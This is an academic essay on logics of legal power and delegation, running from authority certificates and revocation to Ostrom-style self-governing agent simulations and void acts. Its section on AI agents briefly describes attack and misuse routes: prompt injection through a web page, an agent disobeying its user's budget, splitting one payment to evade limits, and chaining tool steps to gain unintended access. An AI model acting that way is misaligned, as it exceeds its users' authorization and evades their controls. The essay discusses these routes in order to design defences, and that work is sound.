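With the first form, A comes about only if i's own proclamation would have been enough. If Olga can't sell her office because she rents it, her lawyer can't sell it in her name either. The second form has no such requirement, so it suits a principal who can't perform the act at all, such as a small child whose guardian sells a house the child inherited.

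Here the operator E stands for direct, personal action and obeys the axiom E<sub>j</sub>E<sub>i</sub>A → ¬E<sub>j</sub>A, which means that an agent who brings about another's action has not personally performed it. The child, not the guardian, has therefore sold the house. This is the right result because the guardian never owned it.

Gelati and colleagues define the connective "A counts as B" as two defeasible conditionals: if A, then B is official, and if A is official, then B is official. The first covers brute facts with institutional effects, as when destroying a receipt frees a debtor from the debt. The second is designed for representation. It lets one institutional act have the effects of another, as when a contract Marc makes in Olga's name has the same effects as one she makes herself.

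A mandate is a duty to act as someone has asked, so a person can have a mandate without being a representative. If a friend agrees to buy a painting for you at an auction but bids in his own name, he owes the auction house the price. A company director is a representative without a mandate if his signature is binding but nobody has asked him to sign anything.

An agent's power to bind a company can differ from his instructions about using it. Suppose Olga has made Marc's signature binding on the company at any price but tells him to pay no more than 200 for a machine. If he signs for 230, the company owes 230, and Marc has to answer to Olga for the difference. The seller could have checked Marc's power but had no way of knowing his instructions.

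### "Says" and "speaks for"

Computer security researchers faced the same problem when deciding which requests a system should grant. Their logics describe "principals", which may be people or programs, and use "A says φ" to mean that principal A makes the statement φ. If A controls an action, the system grants B's request to perform it when one can prove from A's policy that A says B may do so.

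*Permission to Speak* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2009) discusses an administrator who controls the deletion of shared files but has no time to handle every request. She authorizes each group's leader to decide for that group. If the leader says that a file should be deleted, the system should conclude that the administrator says so too.

Writing that implication straight into the administrator's policy is risky, because a leader who could write such implications could give himself control of any file. The logics therefore let a principal add only statements that begin with the principal's own "says". They then need an axiom to make those statements effective. The usual one is called "hand-off":

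A says (φ → A says ψ) → (φ → A says ψ)

If the administrator says that the leader's word commits her, then it does. Unfortunately, Abadi showed that hand-off has a strange consequence in classical logic:

1. A contradiction implies anything, so φ implies "if φ is false, B says ψ", whatever ψ is.
2. If B says φ, then B also says "if φ is false, B says ψ".
3. By hand-off, if φ is false, B does say ψ.

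A group leader who says one false thing therefore counts as saying every statement. For example, if his policy includes the statement that the server room is locked when it isn't, he has given everybody access to everything he controls.

Other researchers responded by moving to intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Dinesh and colleagues keep classical logic and replace hand-off with an axiom about permission, where P<sub>B</sub> means "B may":

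A says P<sub>B</sub>(B says φ) → (B says φ → A says φ)

If A says that B may say φ, then whenever B says φ, A says it too. "Says" here means speaking on somebody's behalf. B "speaks for" A if A says everything B says. A grants this by permitting B to say a contradiction, since a contradiction implies every statement. The logic is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows.

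The notation does not record on whose behalf B is speaking. If two companies let B accept an offer, a single "I accept" commits both, unless the modeller writes the company's name into the statement.

### Power as permission to speak

Dinesh and colleagues offer this axiom as an account of legal power in Hohfeld's sense. A confers a power on B by saying that B may make certain statements on A's behalf. B exercises the power by making such a statement, and the legal change is that A has now made it too.

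This seems to reduce power to permission, which Makinson argued against with his example of the priest. The logic can handle that example because it records who gives each permission. The law says that the priest may pronounce couples married on its behalf, and the bishop says that he may not. These statements come from different sources, so they do not conflict, and the law's statement is enough for the marriage.

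The spending freeze is harder to represent because the employer both lets the head of department sign on its behalf and forbids her to sign. These statements contradict each other if they come from one principal. Dinesh and colleagues attach each statement to a set of laws rather than directly to a principal, so a modeller could put the two in separate sets. One set would then record the head's powers and the other her permissions, but the account was supposed to make that distinction unnecessary.

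The account does better with chains. Suppose a hospital lets a patient empower her mother to decide whether a particular doctor may see the patient's records:

1. The hospital says that the patient may say that the mother may say that the doctor may see the records.
2. The patient says that the mother may say this.
3. By the axiom, the hospital says that the mother may say this.
4. The mother says that the doctor may see the records. By the axiom again, the hospital says so too.

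Gelati and colleagues define the mother's power as a counts-as statement, but Dinesh and colleagues point out that the derivation in Gelati et al.'s logic stops after the third step. The hospital says that the mother's word counts as its own, but no axiom allows the inference that her word does count. The same gap in Jones and Sergot's system kept the board's vote from giving the clerk's signature any effect. On the permission account, a power is already something the hospital says, so the axiom applies to every link in the chain.

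The logic is limited to what people do by making statements. If a court requires a mother to forbid her child to play near a road, then under this logic she has met the requirement once she says the words, even if the child is still by the road. Dinesh and colleagues suggest that an operator for action, like E, would handle such cases better.

### Authority certificates

A bank that receives a payment order has to establish who said what, and when, before it can apply any of these axioms. Sadighi Firozabadi, Sergot and Bandmann designed authority certificates for this purpose. A certificate is a digitally signed statement that confers either access to something or the authority to issue further certificates. It contains:

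- the issuer and the recipient;
- the permission or power it confers;
- the period for which the recipient holds it;
- the time of issue;
- the issuer's digital signature, which reveals any later alteration.

An issuer can cancel a certificate by issuing a revocation. To find out whether agent x holds power P at time t, a checker can work backwards:

1. If x is on the checker's list of sources of authority for P, answer yes.
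2. Otherwise, find a certificate that confers P on x for a period that includes t. Reject it if the signature is wrong or a revocation covers t.
3. Ask whether its issuer had the power to issue it at the time of issue. This means starting again at step 1, with the issuer in place of x, the power to issue in place of P and the time of issue in place of t.
4. If that fails, try another certificate. If no certificate leads back to a source, answer no.

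Each certificate must be older than the one that depends on it, so two agents can't keep each other in office by appointing one another. This rule relies on accurate timestamps, because a manager who controls the clock could continue making appointments after his dismissal by backdating them.

A depth limit is the number of further certificates that can follow in the chain. If Olga gives Marc a certificate with a limit of 1, he can issue one with a limit of 0, whose holder cannot appoint anyone. The checker rejects any certificate whose limit is not lower than that of the certificate it depends on. Bandmann and colleagues generalize the idea by constraining the shapes a chain may take. For instance, an owner might allow only chains that run from a manager to somebody in the accounts department.

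A depth limit only restricts official appointments. A signatory who can't appoint his friend can still sign whatever she puts in front of him, or lend her the device that holds his signing key, and every signature will pass the check.

### Revoking the manager

Olga is the only source of authority for signing the company's contracts. She wants Marc to appoint one signatory, and she doesn't want Marc to sign contracts himself. This is what happens:

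- **1 March:** Olga gives Marc the power to appoint a signatory, with a depth limit of 1.
- **1 April:** Marc appoints Sven, with a limit of 0.
- **10 April:** Sven signs a contract.
- **1 May:** Sven issues a certificate that appoints Tara as a signatory.
- **10 May:** Tara signs a contract.
- **1 June:** Olga revokes Marc's certificate.
- **10 June:** Sven signs another contract.

To check Tara's contract, a supplier finds her certificate, which Sven issued on 1 May. The supplier then checks whether Sven had the power to appoint signatories on that date. He did not, because his only certificate lets him sign contracts and has a limit of 0. Tara's appointment is void, and her contract doesn't bind the company.

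Whether Sven's contract of 10 June is valid depends on how Olga's revocation affects the certificates further down the chain. Under the procedure above, the supplier checks whether Marc had the power on 1 April to appoint Sven. He did, so Sven keeps his power. With cascading revocation, the supplier also checks whether every certificate in the chain is still in force on the day of the signature. Marc's certificate isn't, so Sven lost his power on 1 June.

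| Act | Without cascading | With cascading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April: Marc appoints Sven | Valid | Valid |
| 10 April: Sven signs | Valid | Valid |
| 1 May: Sven appoints Tara | Void | Void |
| 10 May: Tara signs | Void | Void |
| 10 June: Sven signs | Valid | Void |

If Marc has simply retired, Olga has no reason to lose her signatory, and a cascading revocation would stop the company's business until she appointed a new one. If Marc took a bribe to choose Sven, she will want the revocation to cascade.

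Olga may even want to cancel the contract of 10 April. Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues distinguish when someone issues or revokes a certificate from the period it affects, so a revocation can apply retroactively. If Olga revokes Marc's certificate with effect from 1 March, he never had the power to appoint Sven, and everything Sven signed becomes void. The supplier from April then has no contract, despite having checked the chain correctly at the time.

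The check doesn't enforce Olga's wish for a single signatory. If Marc had also appointed Uma, her chain would have the right length and lead back to Olga, as Sven's does. To enforce the limit, the checker needs a record of every certificate Marc has issued and a rule for which one counts.

### Delegating to AI agents

An airline that receives a booking from an AI agent is in the supplier's position. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would let the airline verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the agent needs. The credential identifies the agent and the user, lists the permissions and any restrictions on where they apply, and carries digital signatures. It extends OAuth 2.0, a standard people already use to let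 an app read their calendar, and OpenID Connect, a standard for establishing who a user is.

A user could instead paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to stay within a budget. South and colleagues object that this relies on the model following its instructions even when someone attacks it. They prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. A booking over the limit would then fail, whereas an agent that holds the card could disobey its user and make the booking anyway.

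They also want credentials to describe what an agent is able to do. In their example, an agent that can read only text logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives it all of a patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. It bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. The credentials gave the agent access to the whole file but didn't show that it could read only text. If they had, the portal could have asked for a human review.

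Delegation chains form when one agent passes work to another. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems built for such delegation. They describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it, and sends it to a named recipient outside the organization. Reading the records, sharing the draft with the reviewer and releasing the report need separate authorizations, because access to a document doesn't include authority to pass it on. Processing the records through an outside service would also need authorization, but the assistant may not decide to use one until halfway through the task, so the user can't approve every step in advance.

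Several of the systems use tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen before passing them on. The cryptography guarantees that authority never grows along the chain, but not that the first token had the right scope, which in some systems a model selects by comparing the task with the available permissions. These tokens also don't suit Olga's arrangement with Marc, because he could appoint a signatory without being one, while an agent can pass on only the authority it already has.

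A model reads its instructions and its source material in the same form, so it can mistake one for the other, a problem human delegates rarely face. Zhou and Zhang stress that a retrieved document may supply facts for a decision without having the authority to approve anything. In access control terms, a web page may say that the agent should forward a file, but the page doesn't speak for the user.

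Revocation is difficult too. A reviewing agent may keep working after the assistant that engaged it has changed its plan, and a queued message may go out after the user has withdrawn approval. Cascading revocation would void the reviewer's later acts, but it can't retrieve a copy of the records the reviewer has already stored. Agents that serve several others need a further rule. In the VERA system, an agent keeps its access after a revocation as long as at least one independent path still authorizes it. Under that rule, Sven would have kept his power in June if Olga had also appointed him directly.

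Payment systems bind an authorization to a single transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" tied to the contents of a purchase. Despite the name, these mandates express what the user has authorized, so they are closer to representation than to a duty. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent against the same organizational record that governs human delegates. Before each transaction, its protocol checks that the agent's authority is still current and reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit. Without the overall limit, an agent could split one large payment into many small ones, each backed by a valid delegation chain.

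The record a checker consults can affect how many violations it lets through. In the POLIS experiment from *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), a check against the originating authority let through 0 violations in 96 matched episodes, while a check against a local record let through 22.

### The root authority

Each of these checks ends at a source that the checker accepts without a certificate. That source is Olga for the supplier, the hospital's own policy in the hospital example, and the organization's record in *Provable Authority*. South and colleagues tie each credential to a human user's digital identity, which may be just an email account. A valid credential then shows that someone who controls the account authorized the agent. If the agent is spending an employer's money, the credential doesn't show that the employee had the power to spend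 it.

A cautious supplier could look up Olga in the company register and treat the registrar as the source, but that only moves the root authority back a step. The supplier's checks give the same result whether Olga founded the company or stole it. If her brother gets into the supplier's computer and replaces her key with his, his certificates will pass every test and hers will fail.

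## Agents that make their own rules: Ostrom's principles in code

Olga can settle who signs for her company because she owns it. Fishermen who share a lake may have no owner to turn to, and somebody still has to decide how much each boat can catch. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that made such decisions for themselves. Game theory predicted a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user takes a little too much until nothing is left, although none of them wants that. Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had avoided it by making their own rules, and others whose institutions had failed. She identified eight principles behind the ones that lasted:

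1. It is clear who may draw on the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules for using and supplying the resource suit local conditions.
3. The people whom the rules affect take part in choosing and changing them.
4. Monitors are users of the resource themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions for breaking the rules are graduated.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the community's control of its own institution.
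8. Larger systems consist of layers, with local institutions at the base.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily activity, such as how much each boat may catch. Collective-choice rules determine how members set the operational rules, for instance by a majority vote of boat owners. Constitutional rules determine who can make the collective-choice rules. When people change the rules at one level, they treat the rules above it as fixed. Rules at lower levels are easier to change.

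### Changing the rules while the program runs

Alexander Artikis developed "dynamic specifications", which agents can modify while the system runs. *The open agent society* (Pitt and Artikis, 2015) gives two reasons to allow this: many of a network's sensors may fail at once, and voters may start to manipulate a voting procedure.

The society's everyday activities, such as sharing out water, follow an "object" protocol. At any point the participants can start a "meta" protocol, such as a vote, to change the object protocol, and they can start another above it to change how they vote. Further rules determine who can start a meta protocol and which parts of the object protocol it can alter. Each alterable part has a list of options, so an institution with two ways of admitting members and two ways of expelling them has four possible specifications. The designer can also define a distance between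 specifications and forbid changes that go too far in one step.

In a dynamic specification, the designer writes the rules for every option in advance, and each rule applies only while its option is in force, so a vote only has to change a fluent. This avoids the gap in Jones and Sergot's logic between making a rule official and giving it effect. But members can choose only among options the designer thought of.

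### Six principles as Event Calculus rules

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis used this framework to turn Ostrom's first six principles into Event Calculus rules. An agent can be a member, the gatekeeper, the monitor or the head. The head appoints the gatekeeper and the monitor, runs votes, allocates the resource and imposes sanctions. The rules below are slightly simplified.

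For the first principle, clear boundaries, the gatekeeper has the power to admit applicants:

```
(1) initiates( admit(G, A), member(A) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( pow(G, admit(G, A)) = true, T )

(2) holdsAt( pow(G, admit(G, A)) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( applied(A) = true, T ),
        holdsAt( gatekeeper = G, T ),
        holdsAt( admission = discretionary, T )
```

Under the other admission method, the gatekeeper has this power only if the applicant meets set criteria, such as a clean recent record. Expulsion also has two methods. Under the discretionary method, the gatekeeper can expel any member, while under the jury method, the members must first vote for the expulsion. The gatekeeper has permission to expel only members whose sanctions have reached a set level, even when it has the power to expel others. A gatekeeper with discretion who expels an innocent member therefore breaks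 a rule, but the expulsion still takes effect.

Collective choice, the third principle, needs a power to vote and a duty to report the result honestly:

```
(3) holdsAt( pow(A, vote(A, X, M)) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( status(M) = open, T ),
        holdsAt( member(A) = true, T ),
        not holdsAt( voted(A, M) = true, T )

(4) holdsAt( obl(C, declare(C, W, M)) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( head = C, T ),
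        holdsAt( status(M) = closed, T ),
        wins( W, M, T )

(5) initiates( declare(C, W, M), M = W, T ) ←
        holdsAt( pow(C, declare(C, W, M)) = true, T )
```

M is the issue, X is a vote, and W is the option that wins under the current voting method. Suppose the institution serves members in a queue, and the head opens a ballot on the allocation method. Two members vote for equal rations, and the head closes the ballot. The head is obliged to declare "ration", and by rule 5 this declaration changes the allocation method for everyone.

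If the head declares "queue" instead, that breaks rule 4, but the false declaration is still valid if the head has the power in rule 5 simply by being head. A designer who wants a false declaration to be void has to make that power depend on the count.

The rules for graduated sanctions, the fifth principle, take powers away in steps:

```
(6) initiates( report(B, A, R), offences(A) = N + 1, T ) ←
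        holdsAt( pow(B, report(B, A, R)) = true, T ),
        holdsAt( offences(A) = N, T ),
        holdsAt( allocated(A) = Q, T ),
        R > Q

(7) holdsAt( pow(C, sanction(C, A, S)) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( head = C, T ),
        holdsAt( offences(A) = S, T )

(8) holdsAt( pow(A, demand(A, R)) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( member(A) = true, T ),
        holdsAt( demanded(A) = 0, T ),
        holdsAt( sanction(A) = 0, T )
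```

Suppose a member receives an allocation of 40 units, takes 50, and the monitor reports it. The member's offence count rises to 1, and the head can impose a sanction at level 1. If the head does so, rule 8 removes the member's power to demand anything. The head can later reset the sanction to 0, which restores the power, but the offence stays on record. A second reported offence allows a sanction at level 2, and if that is the institution's threshold, the gatekeeper may expel the member.

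Rule 6 depends on the monitor's report, and Pitt and colleagues assume that the monitor never makes a mistake. A sanctioned member can appeal (the sixth principle), but the head who imposed the sanction also decides the appeal.

The second and fourth principles need similar rules. The head is obliged to allocate what the current method prescribes. Under rationing, this is the smaller of the member's demand and the ration. Only a member can become monitor, and the monitor has to report the level of the resource at regular intervals.

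Pitt and colleagues leave out the last two principles. Their model has no outside authority that could interfere, so the seventh holds by default. The eighth requires nested institutions, and they model only one. They also write no constitutional rules. The head comes from "a different decision arena", so the root authority is once again outside the model.

### Switching the principles on and off

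To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues simulated 120 agents, 100 of them members, who shared a pool of up to 10,000 units. Together, the members demanded about 4,500 units per step. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 steps, and in lean periods it was at most 3,500. The simulation stopped after 500 steps, or earlier if the pool was empty or no members remained. They ran 100 trials of each setting.

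Half the outsiders took from the pool against the rules. In some settings half the members cheated too, taking up to 20% more than their allocation, and another 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. Inspecting a member used 50 units from the pool. Members were suspended for 5, 10 and 15 steps for their first three offences and expelled for the fourth. When the fifth and sixth principles were switched off, members were expelled for their first reported offence. When the third was switched off, an outside official chose the allocation method every 50 steps.

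The last column gives the total the agents took from the pool over an institution's lifetime, in thousands of units. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| Members | Principles in use | When the pool ran out | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | Every trial, around step 140 | 597 |
| All honest | 1 and 2 | A fifth of trials lasted over twice as long | 780 |
| All honest | 1 to 3 | Never | 1,993 |
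| All honest | 1 to 4, frequent inspections | Every trial, before step 150 | 405 |
| All honest | 1 to 4, rare inspections | Very few trials | 1,829 |
| Half cheat, some err | 1 to 3 | Four-fifths of trials before step 140, the rest soon after 300 | 765 |
| Half cheat, some err | 1 to 4 | Very few trials, but most members were expelled | 1,000 |
| Half cheat, some err | 1 to 5 | Never | 1,537 |
| Half cheat, some err | 1 to 6 | Very few trials | 1,581 |

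Whether monitoring was worthwhile depended on whether members cheated. Inspecting a tenth of the members used 500 units a step, enough to ruin an honest community. When half the members cheated and nobody erred by accident, frequent inspections more than doubled the total taken, from 606 to 1,306. Graduated sanctions helped because they let agents who had erred by accident stay in and gave cheats a chance to reform.

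Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but their results don't fully support this. When members were honest, an institution needed only the first three principles, and adding the fourth could destroy it. A few institutions failed even with all six in place.

The large gain from collective choice (780 to 1,993) is also weaker evidence for self-government than it looks. Members typically voted for the queue if the pool was more than three-quarters full and for rations otherwise. They voted at every step, while the outside official followed the same process only once every 50 steps. An official who checked the pool at every step might have done just as well.

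The simulation also did not test misuse of office. Agents could break the rules only by taking too much from the pool. A head could not announce a false result, and a gatekeeper could not expel a rival, although the Event Calculus rules can represent both actions.

### Sharing by "legitimate claims"

Neither a queue nor a ration takes account of what members have contributed. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, looked for a better method in the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Rescher listed seven standards of fair distribution: equality, need, effort, productive contribution, social usefulness, supply and demand, and merit. He thought each was inadequate alone. He held that a fair distribution treats people according to their legitimate claims, and that one has to work out which claims apply in a given case and what to do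 when they conflict.

In the simulation, each agent produces some of the resource but needs more than it produces, so the agents pool what they have. An agent can gain by holding back its contribution, exaggerating its need or taking more than its allocation, but if everybody does this the pool is useless and dissatisfied agents leave. The program shares out the pool as follows:

1. Each claim ranks the agents. For equality, those who have received least on average come first. For contribution, those who have given most do.
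2. With n agents, first place on a ranking earns n points, second place n − 1, and so on. This is the Borda count, an old voting method.
3. The program multiplies the points by the claim's weight and adds them up for each agent.
4. It meets the demands of the agent with the highest score in full, then those of the next, until the pool is empty.

Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, give an example with three agents and three equally weighted claims:

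| Agent | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Agent C goes first. The agents then vote on the weights, and each prefers the claims that ranked it highest. Claim 3 gets 6.5 points, claim 2 gets 6 and claim 1 gets 5.5, so claim 3 gains weight and claim 1 loses weight. C does not stay ahead forever, because an agent that has received a lot drops in the rankings for equality.

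Pitt and colleagues found that only the full set of claims, with weights that the agents voted on, produced a lasting group that benefited the agents who kept the rules. These agents also preferred to join these groups. Shares were more equal, relative to demand, than under equal rations or fixed weights. A single round could be rather unfair, because the agents at the end of the queue got nothing, but the differences nearly cancelled out over many rounds. Ospina and Sánchez have since built a model of distributive justice for ad hoc networks, in which devices share resources without a central controller.

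"Legitimate" here describes a claim to a share of the resource, not a claim to rule. Holding office still improves an agent's place in the queue, because the program measures social usefulness by how long an agent has served as head.

Voting on the rules did not always work. In another of these experiments, the head could increase the number of inspections after a reported violation. Without a maximum, frequent cheating drove the number up until inspections had used the whole pool. The group survived only when the designers set a maximum that it could not change. *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* describes self-modification of rules as a fundamental dilemma for designers, who have to leave a system free enough to adapt.

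### Language models that share a fishery

The agents in these simulations follow simple formulas. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues put language models in a similar position in a simulation called GovSim. The models play fishermen who decide each month how much to catch and then talk freely, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. The simulation ends after 12 months, or earlier if the fish run out. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups failed to preserve the resource.

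Later studies gave some agents official roles. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), the agents elect a leader who guides the discussion, but each agent still decides its own catch, so the election does not give the leader the power to make binding rules.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) instead gave one agent an advantage that nobody had voted for. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. When the agents are equals, each can take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it.

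Borah reports detailed results for six models, with five runs each. The pool lasted all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs among equals, 14 with a boss, 7 with a king and 4 with a king who could lie. Results varied greatly by model. Under a king, groups running GPT-4o always survived and those running GPT-5 never did, though the GPT-5 groups always survived under a boss. The rules entitled the kings to every dollar they took, so the acts that emptied the pool were valid.

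*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest successor to the Ostrom work. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round to stay in the game. They can propose laws as short Python programs, which may change catch limits, move savings between agents or expel somebody. A checker tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters its effects. Laws that win a majority run automatically in every later round. Unlike the members in Pitt's testbed, these agents write their own rules rather than use prepared ones, although the checker limits what a law can change.

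Rehm ran 40 games per setting, using eight models. When fish were plentiful, no one starved in 30 games where the agents could make laws and in 21 where they could not. That difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. In the harshest setting, the lake eventually yielded only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five, and the agents who could make laws avoided starvation in one game out of 40.

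They did think of expelling somebody. Of 2,171 proposals across the three levels of scarcity, 17% would have expelled an agent whom the preview named, but only 1.6% of these passed. Other changes to the harshest setting helped more:

- **Extended reasoning** raised the number of successes to 11, and in every one of them the group had reduced its membership.
- **A shared treasury** of 100 units also produced 11 successes. In ten of these all five agents stayed, because they voted to share the savings.
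- **A dictator** who could enact laws without a vote produced six successes. Every expulsion law passed, but that was often not enough to save the group.

Rehm then replayed the vote on one expulsion law many times, changing only the law's details and how it was presented. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effects. A difference remained when voters saw the full source code, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

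### Survival, satisfaction and the right to rule

All these experiments measure how long a resource lasts, how much the agents get from it or how evenly they share it. A price-fixing cartel could do well on all of these measures. It has a clear membership, quotas, inspections, graduated penalties and meetings where members vote, and it may satisfy its members for decades at their customers' expense. Satisfaction in the simulations rises when an agent receives what it demanded, whatever the agent might believe about the head's right to allocate, so it is not even evidence of descriptive legitimacy. Rehm's main measure counts a game as a success if the group expelled members but nobody starved.

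If survival were the test, Rehm's results would also give some support to dictatorship in a famine, since the dictators did slightly better than the voters, though the difference could be chance.

Defenders of the Ostrom approach can reply that taking part in making the rules is a component of legitimacy, whether or not it helps conserve the fish. Pitt and colleagues cite a human-rights principle that all people have a right to participate in decisions that affect their lives. They also draw on the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, who argues that people should comply with a decision they think mistaken partly because the procedure gave them an adequate opportunity to participate. A fisherman who voted against rationing and lost therefore has a reason to comply that a peasant under Borah's king lacks. On this view, the third principle would matter even if an attentive official could have kept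 the pool just as full.

This reply gives the formalism a practical use. A program can determine from a list of events whether the members had the power to vote on a rule, whether they used it and whether the head declared the right result. A chain of certificates that ends with Olga shows only that she approved.

But the program cannot settle who should have had a vote. Ostrom's third principle refers to the people the rules affect, which would include the cartel's customers. Rule 3 above instead gives the vote to members, and the gatekeeper decides who becomes a member. In the testbed, the 20 outsiders had no say in a rule that eliminated them for a first reported offence. Rehm's replayed ballots raise another difficulty, because whoever designs the preview can change the outcome without taking away anyone's vote. Solum required a procedure to be accurate as well as open to participation.

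## Void acts, de facto control and the seizure of power

Under Pitt and colleagues' rules, a head's false announcement of a vote is valid, but the same announcement by an ordinary member would be void.

A void act lacks the institutional effect its agent intended, but it keeps all its physical effects, and people may rely on it for years. In 1867, Tennessee's legislature gave the powers of the Shelby County court to a new board of commissioners. The board bought shares in a railroad and paid with 300 bonds of $1,000 each. Tennessee's supreme court later held that the legislature had no power to create the board, so the board had never legally existed. Meanwhile, the bonds had reached investors, and the county had used its rights as a shareholder, raised taxes and paid off a large part of the debt. When an investor sued over 29 unpaid bonds, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Shelby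 County* (1886) that they were void and the county owed him nothing, because the law creating the board was "as inoperative as though it had never been passed".

A void act can also have other institutional effects. When Ben banged the mallet without being the chair, the meeting stayed open, but he got a reprimand. Similarly, an arrest by somebody with no power to arrest may count as false imprisonment.

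### Able without power, empowered without means

In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Andrea Marino, Giovanni Sileno, Thomas van Binsbergen and Tom van Engers present a model that tracks what agents can do separately from what they have the institutional power to do. They built it partly because AI agents with tools may combine the effects of several steps to gain access that the designers never intended.

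The operational part of the model is a Petri net, a diagram that engineers use to describe processes. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent actions. An action is available when every place leading into it holds enough tokens. Performing the action removes the required tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to. A separate list shows which agents can perform which actions. An agent is able to perform an action at a given moment if the action is available and the agent is listed for it.

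The institutional part records the powers and duties each agent has at a given moment. A set of rules called the policy updates this record whenever an agent acts.

In the paper's example, loosely based on a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego, an owner hands goods to a broker, who is to sell them on the owner's behalf. The broker can sell only if the owner has told him to, his mandate is still active and he still has the goods. At the start, the broker has the power to sell, the owner has the powers to instruct him and to end the arrangement, and a creditor has the power to make the broker bankrupt. The policy is as follows:

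| Action | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner tells the broker to sell | The broker's duty to sell | The owner's power to instruct |
| The broker sells | Nothing | The broker's duty to sell |
| The owner ends the arrangement | Nothing | The broker's power to sell and the owner's power to end the arrangement |
| The creditor makes the broker bankrupt | The creditor's power to seize the goods | The broker's power to sell and the creditor's power to bankrupt him |
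| The creditor seizes the goods | Nothing | The creditor's power to seize |

An agent has an "illegitimate ability" if it can perform an action now but has no power that covers it. A power is "ungrounded" if its holder cannot exercise it now or at any later stage the process could reach. Duties can be ungrounded too. Different sequences of actions produce different mismatches:

- **The owner instructs, then the broker sells.** The goods are gone, but the broker still has the power to sell them, so this power is ungrounded.
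- **The owner instructs, then the creditor bankrupts the broker.** The broker has lost the power to sell, but he still has the goods and an active mandate, so he has an illegitimate ability. The policy also leaves his duty to sell in place, so he now has a duty to do something he has no power to do.
- **The owner instructs, then the creditor bankrupts the broker and seizes the goods.** The broker has an ungrounded duty to sell goods that he no longer has.

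Nobody breaks a rule in any of these sequences. The mismatches come from the system's design, and a designer can find them before deployment by searching every state the system can reach.

If the bankrupt broker sells the goods anyway, the policy removes his duty to sell, and the creditor is left with an ungrounded power to seize goods that the buyer has already taken. The model does not settle whether the buyer owns them, because the policy updates the record in the same way whether or not the person acting had the power. In the systems of Artikis and colleagues, the sale would be void, while eFLINT would by default let it take effect and report a violation. A judge would have to decide whether the buyer or the creditor bears the loss.

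### Why new rules don't remove old abilities

The researchers prove that changing the policy never changes what agents are able to do. Any sequence of actions that the Petri net allows can happen under every policy, because a policy only determines which powers and duties are on record after each step. A policy also cannot add a sequence that the net does not allow. The same token distributions are therefore reachable under every policy, and abilities depend only on the tokens and on the list of who can perform which actions.

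It follows that the two kinds of mismatch need repairs in different places:

| Mismatch | Repair by taking something away | Repair by adding something |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate ability | Remove the ability by changing the process | Grant the power by changing the rules |
| Ungrounded power | Withdraw the power by changing the rules | Provide the means by changing the process |

The researchers accept only repairs that take something away, unless there is an independent reason to add something. Otherwise a designer could "repair" the broker's illegitimate ability by giving bankrupt brokers the power to sell.

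The researchers add a rule that a sale removes the power to sell, which would otherwise remain. No such rule can stop the bankrupt broker from selling, so they change the process to make bankruptcy use up the mandate token that a sale requires. Because a process in which nobody can do anything would also be perfectly aligned, they require that the repaired process can still end in a sale, in the owner ending the arrangement, or in a seizure.

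The proof is sound, but it depends on a policy that only keeps records. In practice, people read a bankruptcy order and act on it. A warehouse keeper who learns of the order may refuse to release the goods, in which case a change in the rules has removed an ability. To represent him, a modeller has to add a token for the order to the Petri net and make the release of the goods depend on it. This matters more for governments than for brokers, because most of what an official can do depends on other people obeying. A general dismissed by letter loses the ability to move an army only if the army acts on the letter.

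### Acting for an office one does not hold

People can seize power by taking control without holding any office, as an armed group does when it occupies a capital. They can also pass as an office-holder, or use powers they really have to enlarge their office or obtain a higher one.

A program that tests each act against the actor's powers will mark an armed group's decrees void, and an impostor's orders too if its record of who holds which office is correct. Courts, however, often uphold acts by people who only appeared to hold an office, because treating everything they did as void would harm members of the public who had no reason to doubt them. Lawyers call such a person a de facto officer (an officer in fact), as opposed to a de jure officer, who holds the office by law.

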